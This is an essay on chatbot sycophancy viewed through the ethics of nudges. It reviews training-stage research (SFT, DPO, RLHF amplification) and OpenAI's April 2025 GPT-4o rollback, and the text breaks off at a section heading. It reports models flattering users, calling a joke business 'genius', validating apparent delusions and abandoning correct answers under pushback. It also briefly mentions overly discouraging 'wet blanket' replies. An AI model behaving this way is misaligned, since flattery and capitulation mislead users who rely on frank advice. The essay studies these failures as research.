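# Sycophancy and other unintended habits of AI models as nudges that no one chose

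## What makes a nudge legitimate, and how a chatbot acquires its habits

A nudge is a feature of a choice situation that predictably shifts what people do without removing any options or much changing their incentives. The term comes from behavioural economics, and most of the debate about nudges concerns governments and employers who deliberately arrange menus, forms and default settings. Chatbots also shift what people do, partly through habits that their makers never set as a goal. The best known is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter, validate or agree with the user more than the facts or merits support.

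In April 2025 a user of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT described a joke business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". According to Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*, the chatbot called the plan "genius" and added, "You're not selling poop. You're selling a feeling". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* recounts that it also suggested the user invest $30,000. The exchange became known through a Reddit post, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists it among user reports, so the exact wording rests on one person's account. There is better evidence for the general pattern, because OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update had made the model flatter people and urge impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended. Its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy.

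The user could have dismissed the advice, and the reply didn't remove any option or change its price. In that respect the reply looks like a nudge, but no one at OpenAI had chosen it.

### The cafeteria and the definition

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the idea its name. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) begins with Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large city school system. She varies the display from school to school, putting desserts first, last or in a separate line, and placing either carrot sticks or French fries at eye level. The menu stays the same, but consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 per cent. Carolyn is fictional, so the figure illustrates the effect but isn't evidence for it. The book's real example comes from Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, where staff tested urinals etched with the image of a housefly and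 found that the image cut spillage by 80 per cent.

Carolyn's friends suggest several ways to use this power. She could arrange the food to make the students best off, shuffle it at random, maximise profit, or favour whichever supplier pays the largest bribe. She could also try the option that sounds most respectful, which is to reproduce what the students would choose on their own. This is hard to do because their choices depend on the order in which they see the food, and the food has to be in some order. Thaler and Sunstein use the term choice architect for anyone responsible for organising the context in which other people decide, and remark that most choice architects do not realise they are one.

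Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a predictable way", provided that it forbids nothing, leaves economic incentives roughly as they were, and is easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. It is less clear whether a nudge must also be well meant. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, read Thaler and Sunstein as requiring that a nudge leave people better off by their own judgment. They consider this too narrow, since a default that registers people as organ donors benefits somebody else. The definition doesn't state this requirement, and Thaler and Sunstein also describe some bad influences as nudges, such as a cheap introductory offer that renews automatically at a higher rate. Some later definitions,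 including the one Hansen (2016) proposes in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, cover only deliberate attempts to influence.

### Transparency and easy exit

A definition of nudges leaves open which ones are acceptable. Two conditions for acceptability recur in the literature. The transparency condition requires that the people nudged can find out about the nudge, or that its author could defend it publicly. The easy-exit condition requires that people can easily avoid or resist the nudge.

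Thaler and Sunstein's standard for transparency is what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle. It bars a government from adopting a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens, and Thaler and Sunstein think it is a good guideline for private firms too. One reason they give is that officials who break the principle face embarrassment or worse when the policy comes to light. The more important reason is respect, because a government that steers citizens by means it could not defend to them treats them as tools. A firm that automatically enrols its workers in a pension plan meets the principle, because it does so openly and can honestly say that most workers will be better off.

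Subliminal advertising is a problem for this account. Suppose a government announces in advance that it will use hidden images to fight violent crime, and defends the programme openly. It seems to satisfy the publicity principle, but Thaler and Sunstein still tend to object, because people can't monitor an influence they can't see. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue more generally in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still be unacceptable.

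Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, explains what the principle leaves out by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. A government can announce that it uses a certain kind of psychological mechanism (type interference transparency), or it can act so that people can recognise each use of the mechanism as it happens (token interference transparency). It could announce both a cafeteria scheme and a scheme that splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, but only in the cafeteria could people notice that they were being steered.

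Bovens thinks that a billboard beside every cafeteria food line explaining the research would weaken the nudge, because the mechanisms "typically work better in the dark". His example is a buyer who adds an expensive radio to a new car but would never spend the same money on it a day later. Once somebody points this out, buyers try to correct themselves. This is plausible for one kind of purchase, though the size of the effect would have to be measured by experiment. Because he expects full disclosure to weaken nudges, Bovens settles for transparency in principle, meaning that a watchful person must be able to identify the intention behind the arrangement and blow the whistle. He wants everyone to have this ability, not just watchdogs with sophisticated equipment, because it protects the minority who never agreed to be steered.

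The easy-exit condition is hard to pin down, and Thaler and Sunstein admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Their ideal is an exit that takes one click. An employee who wants to leave an automatic pension plan typically has to fill in and return a form, which they regard as more than a click but still little effort. Effort counts as well as money, so placing sweets in an obscure corner of a shop is a nudge only if customers can find them without much searching. Hansen doubts that this gives a usable cutoff. A 5-cent charge for a plastic bag counts as a nudge and a 5-dollar charge does not, but it is unclear where between them the change occurs, and mental effort varies from person to person.

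Avoiding an influence is also different from knowing about it, as De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. The distinction matters with a chatbot because a user can escape the flattery with one click, by closing the window, but loses the advice too. Someone who wants to keep the advice has to discount the praise by about the right amount, and knowing how much praise there is helps a good deal.

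Both conditions depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook in Carolyn's case. The publicity principle requires that someone selected the policy with an aim they could defend. To announce a type of nudge, someone must know which mechanism is at work and be in a position to tell people. Bovens's watchful person looks for an intention, so there must be one to find. Hansen gives a more exact test in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, where a nudge counts as transparent only if those affected can work out the architect, the intention and the means. An influence with no intention behind it would fail that test even if no one had hidden anything. Easy exit requires less, because the influence needs no aim, but someone must still know the effect well enough to say what avoiding it would involve, and must be able to keep it easy to avoid.

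Carolyn supplies everything on this list: she arranged the food, she can say why, she knows from the experiment what the arrangement does, and she could hang up a sign tomorrow. Ivanković and Moles distinguish choice architecture, an environment that someone has consciously modified with an awareness of how it will affect behaviour, from the wider category of choice environments, which can influence people without any conscious intervention. A cafeteria whose staff put the food out in whatever order the crates arrive is a choice environment, and the children in it will still eat more of whatever is in front.

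### How a chatbot is made

It is not obvious which of the two a chatbot resembles, because people make many deliberate decisions in building one. The first stage, pre-training, adjusts a neural network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well how a text continues. Companies rarely publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team first trained the network on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and academic papers. They then trained it on 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on a batch of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but is not yet much of an assistant.

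Post-training turns it into one, and takes far less time. This stage took about nine of the roughly 56 days that the larger Olmo model needed. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. At OpenAI, these are ideal responses written by people or existing models.

Next comes preference training, in which the model learns to favour answers that people, or other models, rated higher. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals (scores that training pushes the model to raise) rates them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer, and says that the choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behaviour. Another method,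 direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring step. Ettinger and colleagues use DPO first and then reinforcement learning, with many rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company trains its Claude models towards a written constitution and pays crowd workers for preference selection, among other tasks.

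Developers train the model by choosing examples and scores, not by writing code that makes it flatter people. The model ends up with dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way across many conversations. The developers wanted some of these. An unintended disposition is one that training produced although no one set it as a goal.

After training, the company adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. It can change the model's behaviour without retraining. When Anthropic tested its model on its consumer site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. Some products also insert stored information about the user at this point. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) look for pressure to agree in three places: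 the human preference data, the grading instructions that developers give to automated judges, and the personal context that reaches the model during use.

The release tests come last. As OpenAI described them in May 2025, they comprised automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions in which staff tried to get a feel for the model, safety evaluations that could block a launch, and trials with a small number of users. Developers have since begun to score sycophancy specifically, but reducing one disposition may increase its opposite. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a marked improvement on sycophancy and a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, meaning unduly discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

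### The forms of sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, since users are often right and agreeing with them is not in itself a fault. A model is sycophantic when it validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment in a context that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automated grader first judges how well founded the user's claim is, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. One of the steps is omission, so a reply can be sycophantic because of what it leaves out. The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

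The plainest of these habits is false agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that agrees. The paper counts such a reply as false agreement only if the same model answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally, which excludes errors the model would make anyway.

Giving way under pushback takes at least two turns. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses conversations in which the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user objects with one of ten stock phrases. The model capitulates if it then accepts the claim. In a parallel version, the assistant has stayed neutral on a matter of opinion, and it fails if it adopts the user's opinion as its own after pushback. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a similar pattern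 in real use, with sycophantic behaviour in 18 per cent of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those without pushback. The comparison is observational, and people may push back most on questions where a frank answer is hardest to give. Anthropic guesses that training for helpfulness and empathy makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under pressure. If that is right, the habit would be a by-product of two qualities that the company did want.

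*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise from agreement. Agreement is about whether the model adopts a position, while praise is about how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. A model can correct an essay's thesis and still call the essay brilliant. Most of the excessive praise recorded in the paper was for what users had produced, and less was for the users themselves. The reply about the novelty business is an example of excessive praise, and it also endorsed the plan.

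The remaining form, validation of the person, is the least explicit. The model affirms the user's feelings or accepts their framing without making a claim that could be checked. Anthropic's examples are agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side, and agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Its classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The classifier was a Claude model, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its results by hand, so the difference between topics is probably more reliable than either figure.

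Researchers disagree about how closely these forms are related. *Sycophantic Praise* treats praise and validation as more and less explicit forms of one tendency, whereas *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* presents false agreement and praise as separate behaviours inside the model. The forms also differ in how easily a user can catch them. Anyone can check a subtraction by redoing it, but someone who has described a quarrel from their own side has no correct answer to compare with the reply. Bovens's watchful person would have little evidence of the nudge in that case.

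By choosing the example answers, the reward signals and the release date, OpenAI arranged the situation in which a user asked about selling novelty sticks. It did not choose the chatbot's praise, which went against its written rules. How do the transparency and easy-exit conditions apply when no one designed a nudge, intended its effect or knew about it?

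## How training produces agreement that no one asked for

Whether anyone could have disclosed the chatbot's flattery, or made it easier to avoid, depends partly on where it came from. A common explanation is that it comes from the choices of people who compare answers during preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) trace this explanation to 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues. Sharma's team found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across four kinds of open-ended task, then looked for its source in human preference data from Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one, and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored such answers higher too.

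This shows that raters like agreement, but not that their preference makes models sycophantic. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions after pre-training alone, and that preference training neither increased nor removed this tendency. But in 2023 a blogger known as nostalgebraist reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. It was hard to settle which stage of training produces sycophancy because few developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage. Some open models now come with checkpoints, and between August and November 2026 three research groups used them to look for the origin of sycophancy and reached conflicting answers.

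### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how raters could be responsible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of preference training, a developer first builds a reward model that predicts people's choices between answers, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores from it.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

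P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal. A gap of 0.5 raises it to 62 per cent, and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent. The developer knows the raters' choices but not the scores, so fitting means finding the scores that make those choices most likely.

When developers then train the chatbot, they don't let it chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as its answers diverge from those of the starting model, which has normally gone through SFT already. This trade-off has a known solution. For a given prompt, the trained model gives each answer with

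new probability = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

where β (beta) is the strength of the training pressure and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised form, training creates no new answers. It makes some of the starting model's answers more common and others rarer, in proportion to the weight exp(β × r).

From this formula Shapira and colleagues derive how much training changes the rate of any behaviour that one can score. The change equals the covariance between the behaviour and the weight exp(β × r) across the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement with a user's false belief rises exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight. The same theorem applies to long or cheerful answers. Training can therefore increase agreement without anyone intending or noticing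 it, provided that agreement tends to accompany whatever earns reward.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time. Raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one prefer the agreeing reply 62 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 0.5. Assume for simplicity that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7. The odds rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.16, so the trained model agrees about 54 per cent of the time. If the starting model had agreed only 2 per cent of the time, the same training would have raised that to about 5 per cent.

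The low starting rate protects the model because the size of the change depends on p(1 − p), where p is the rate before training. This product is close to zero for a model that almost never endorses the falsehood. With stronger pressure, the trained habit can exceed the preference behind it. If β were 4 instead of 2, the model that started at 30 per cent would end at 76 per cent, although raters chose the agreeing reply only 62 per cent of the time.

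Training can reduce sycophancy even when most comparisons favour it. Under weak training pressure, the direction of change depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. If the agreeing reply wins 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the remaining pair, where agreeing would be dangerous, the average is negative and training would make the model agree less. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others and make the model agree more often again.

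Raters might prefer agreement because a supportive reply seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used as a reward signal in April 2025. Raters can reward one reply for agreeing with a climate sceptic and another for agreeing with a climate activist, so a dataset that covers both sides evenly can still train a model to agree with users.

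To find out how common the tilt is in real reward models, the team took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so correcting replies scored higher on most prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple way to select more strongly for reward. With more candidates, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher and decreased on the others.

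These results support the predicted direction of change. They are weaker evidence of its size in a commercial model, because the theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and the team instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting replies.

The same mathematics yields a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove which amount stops the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the invented example it is 0.5, the same as the raters' tilt. The model would then stay at 30 per cent, because the correction stops sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users imply their beliefs without stating them.

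### Sycophancy from data that contained none

On this account, sycophancy grows because the comparisons favour agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which it grew even though the comparisons did not favour agreement.

Researchers tested the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After the model answered, the user objected with one of eleven phrases, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The sycophancy rate was the share of these exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer. It was 12 per cent after SFT, 32 per cent after DPO and 33 per cent after the final reinforcement learning. After DPO, the rate ranged from zero to 92 per cent depending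 on the phrase.

The DPO dataset contained about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. In nearly half of them, the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, was always labeled better than the answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. This method, delta learning, relies on the idea that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two teachers. For about as many pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were synthetic conversations of several turns. None of these methods relies on human raters.

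Blank and colleagues searched the dataset for examples of giving way under pressure and found no clear ones. Only 4 per cent of the pairs had more than one turn, and in just 11 pairs did the user correct the model on a fact. In those, the user typically asked the model to add something it had missed, and the two answers differed only in quality. To check whether the data rewarded agreement in general, the team had an automated judge score every pair for agreement with the user. The better and worse answers agreed about equally often. When only one of the two endorsed a false belief, it was the better answer in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for true beliefs, so someone checking the data for flattery would have concluded that it taught the model to correct people.

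The cause was which model had written the preferred answers. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6 per cent. When the team trained the SFT model on the delta-learning pairs alone, its rate rose to about 35 per cent. When they kept the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers counted as the better ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

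Swapping the labels doesn't eliminate sycophancy, as the reversed model still gave way 82 per cent of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer. It was also less accurate, scoring 39 per cent on the full set of questions against 58 per cent with the original labels, partly because it often failed to state an answer within the test's length limit.

The team then trained 15 student models with different pairs of teachers. The natural logarithm of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected teacher's, ln(s_C / s_R), explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). This measure comes from the mathematics of DPO, which defines an answer's reward by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model. If one teacher wrote all the better answers and another all the worse ones, the reward that best explains the labels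 is the log of how much more likely the chosen teacher was than the rejected one to write a given answer. Anything the chosen teacher does more often then earns reward, even if no one meant to compare it. This is consistent with the amplification theorem, because sycophancy still correlates with reward, but here the correlation comes from the choice of teachers and doesn't require a biased rater.

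Fifteen models are a small sample. Larger models also tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the students might have been responding to ability in general. One pair of teachers helps to separate sycophancy from ability. In the older Olmo 2 family, the smaller model gives way 46 per cent of the time and the larger one 27 per cent. The student that learned to prefer the smaller model's answers reached 18 per cent, while the student that learned to prefer the larger model's stayed at 12 per cent. In this case, the more sycophantic teacher produced the more sycophantic student, even though that teacher was the smaller model.

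Much of the increase in sycophancy seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers. When the team trained the SFT model only to imitate the better answers, its sycophancy rate rose to just 21 per cent. Six other methods that use contrasting examples produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO did. Contrast may also explain why the released DPO model gave way more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of its two main teachers.

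Since no particular examples cause the habit, deleting suspicious ones hardly helps. The team scored each pair by how closely it matched the change that DPO had made to the model's internal activity, and removed the closest matches. Deleting 30,000 examples this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent in other researchers' work, but deleting 60,000 had little effect here. This may be because 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full rise.

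A more varied set of teachers did make a difference. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected brought the rate to 21 per cent. Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, was trained on preference data drawn entirely from a varied pool, and its rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent during DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27 per cent. All the students had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the test covers only factual questions with lettered answers, so the mechanism may explain less about larger models or other forms of sycophancy.

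### The case for earlier stages

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, trace the habit to a stage before preference training. They tested checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a smaller open model from Hugging Face, on three benchmarks, which cover rebuttals to factual answers, matters of opinion, and requests for personal advice. In all nine comparisons between a model after SFT and the same model after preference training, the SFT model's sycophancy score was at least 92 per cent of the later score. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

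The 92 per cent figure compares levels of sycophancy, so it includes whatever sycophancy the model had before SFT. Each question on the opinion test has two options, so a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50 per cent. Tülu 3 scored 84.8 per cent after SFT and 92.0 per cent after DPO. Measured from a 50 per cent baseline, it had come 83 per cent of the way to its final score by the end of SFT, which leaves DPO a larger share than the 92 per cent figure suggests.

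The evidence is stronger for personal advice. The benchmark measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The average rate rose between the end of pre-training and the end of SFT, from 53 to 84 per cent in Olmo 3 and from 48 to 75 per cent in Tülu 3. Preference training then changed the average by no more than 4 points in any of the three families. The starting figures are uncertain because base models often produce incoherent text, and the team could score only a minority of their replies. But the later figures are far above those for people. On one set of advice questions, Olmo 3 validated the user in 84 per cent of replies after SFT, while human respondents did so in 19 per cent.

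Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test came in the final stage of reinforcement learning, when its score went from 82 to 94 per cent. That stage relies heavily on answers that a program can check, so raters' preference for agreement and flattering example answers do not easily explain the rise.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. Strengthening it made replies more sycophantic, though only slightly in Olmo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the pattern. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

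This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. The top-scoring datasets include collections of maths word problems, and it isn't obvious how these would teach a model to flatter anyone. In one problem, a Mr Johnson takes his children to the pool. The measure may be responding to cheerful words and named characters, which the team noticed in the high-scoring examples. The team also found that in all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training seems to select somewhat for the pattern.

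The paper's title refers to the question of who is responsible for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues argue that if preference training is the cause, the fault seems to lie with users and what they like, whereas developers decide what goes into the SFT data. They add that developers tend to benefit from the engagement sycophancy brings, while users are the most likely to suffer from it. They conclude that developers' decisions about data may be more responsible than human preferences, and that prevention should begin with pre-training and SFT data.

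Users' tastes are hard to separate from developers' data, however. Frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, and those models had gone through preference training themselves. If their raters favored agreement, the new models could have picked up the habit through imitation, before any preference training of their own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such an influence, because the recipes of the frontier models are secret. As a first check, they scored a public set of preferences from Reddit, which came out below both the SFT data and the preference data, but this reveals little about the private ratings behind commercial models. Olmo 3's developers assembled its preference data by choosing teacher models and an automated judge, so blaming preference training there also means blaming developers' decisions.

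### Why two tests of the same model disagree

Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate from 12 to 32 per cent, while Yang and colleagues found a change from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent on their rebuttal benchmark. Both groups tested the same released checkpoints of Olmo 3, so the difference must come from the tests.

The most important difference is what the user says. The eleven objections behind the rise from 12 to 32 per cent never mention an alternative answer, whereas the rebuttals in the other test always do, and the stronger versions add a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. Half of the rebuttals also come before the question, when the model has not yet given an answer in the conversation. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a wrong answer and reported those results separately, which allows a closer comparison.

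| Share of Olmo 3's correct answers that became wrong (%) | After SFT | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: objection names no answer | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Blank and colleagues: objection names a wrong answer | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Yang and colleagues: wrong answer named, mathematics | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Yang and colleagues: wrong answer named, medicine | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
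| Yang and colleagues: wrong answer named, both subjects | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |

When the objection named a wrong answer, the SFT model gave in almost every time, so DPO could hardly make it give in more often. A study would therefore have needed bare objections to detect DPO's effect on this model, and objections that named a wrong answer to show how compliant the model already was after SFT.

Subject and format also contribute. The combined figure of 63.8 per cent hides a rise in mathematics and a fall in medicine. The multiple-choice questions were easy, since 49 different checkpoints had all answered them correctly. They also required the model to reply with a single letter. In the other test, the model wrote out its answers to school mathematics problems and medical questions, and another model judged whether they were right.

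### Deferring to a claim and giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues suggest how the findings fit together. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, including Olmo 2 but not Olmo 3, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In one version of the test, the user suggested an answer in the same message as the question ("I think the answer is B"). In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

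They also distinguished how far a claim moves a model from whether it changes the answer. The team calls the model's initial preference for its own answer over a particular wrong one the gap, and measures it as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The push is how much a suggestion reduces the gap. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

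Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent and a certain wrong answer 10 per cent. The gap in log-probability is ln 8, or about 2.1, so a user's claim that pushes the model towards the wrong answer by 2.5 is enough to change its answer. If further training changes the probabilities to 98 and 0.5 per cent, the gap grows to 5.3, and even a push of 4 doesn't change the answer. A test that looked only at the model's answers would show that it had become more resistant, even though the user's claim now moves it further than before.

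The real models followed a similar pattern. Post-training multiplied their top answer's lead over the next-best one by about 2 to 20, with much smaller changes in accuracy. Every base model already tended to defer. A claim from a professor moved both the base models and the released models trained from them more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons, four datasets and five pairs of base and released models, the order was the same in 196 of 200 cases. This deference presumably reflects how claims and answers go together in the text that base models learned from. Part of it is cruder than trust in a source, since a sentence that mentioned option B without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

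Giving way when a user disagrees has a different origin. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, whether it had held them firmly or loosely. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely. The habit was present by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often and DPO reduced the rate, which matches what Blank and colleagues measured in the same model. In Olmo 2, by contrast, the rate grew at each stage.

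An objection that named an answer was far more effective. When the original question included "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models changed between 12 and 52 per cent of their correct answers. When the same words came as a reply to the model's own answer, they changed 61 to 100 per cent. Olmo 2 always gave up even its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would yield less when it was surer of its answer. The released version of Qwen2.5 behaved this way, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to produce this compliance.

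Separating deference to a claim in the prompt from yielding to a bare objection removes much of the conflict. Base models scored between 59 and 78 per cent on the rebuttal benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, and part of this is probably deference to a claim in the prompt, because half the rebuttals come before the question. The habit of yielding to a bare objection comes later, partly from SFT. DPO can then raise or lower the rate, depending on which models wrote the better and worse answers. Where human ratings favour agreement, RLHF can strengthen the habit further.

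Some questions remain open. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3 to 4 billion weights abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. They also read only a single letter from each reply, so their results can't show how a model would respond to someone describing a quarrel. The advice benchmark is the best evidence on that kind of validation, and it points to SFT. None of the four papers tracks excessive praise across training stages, although praise was the most striking feature of the reply about the novelty business. The open models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose intermediate checkpoints remain private.

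### What people chose and what they didn't

People made decisions at every stage of training, including which models wrote the example answers, whose answers counted as better and how strongly to optimize for reward. These decisions could be sensible and have nothing to do with agreement. For example, the Olmo team paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B to exploit the difference in quality between them.

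No one chose for a base model to defer to a professor, for Olmo 3 to abandon correct answers more than twice as often as its stronger teacher, or for the final round of training to make the model agree with more of its users' opinions.

With the two Qwen teachers, the developers couldn't have found the problem by reading the data. They could have found a warning by testing the teachers, as Blank and colleagues did with 11,000 short exchanges per model. But that work appeared in August 2026, after the Olmo team had released the model. Until then, the team had much less reason to think that a student would pick up a teacher's habit of giving way from answers in which the teacher never gave way.

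## How a sycophantic model passed its release checks: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had more warning than the Olmo team. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, some OpenAI staff tried the new version and disliked how it behaved. The company published a brief account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May that describes the training and testing.

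The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Users were posting examples, and VentureBeat (2025) described one in which the chatbot praised the clarity and self-trust of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. By then the update had been fully live for about three days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

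### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff typically test many small training changes separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. The April changes included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

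An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply earns one more point of reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.4. Any single change leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.6, and any two leave it ahead by 0.2. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery even though each change passed its own test.

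One of the April changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and as the amplification theorem predicts, even a mild preference can grow under training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the model was already under some pressure to flatter before the update.

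OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals or what the primary signal measured, so outsiders can't calculate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it described feedback as one of several factors. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

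### The release checks

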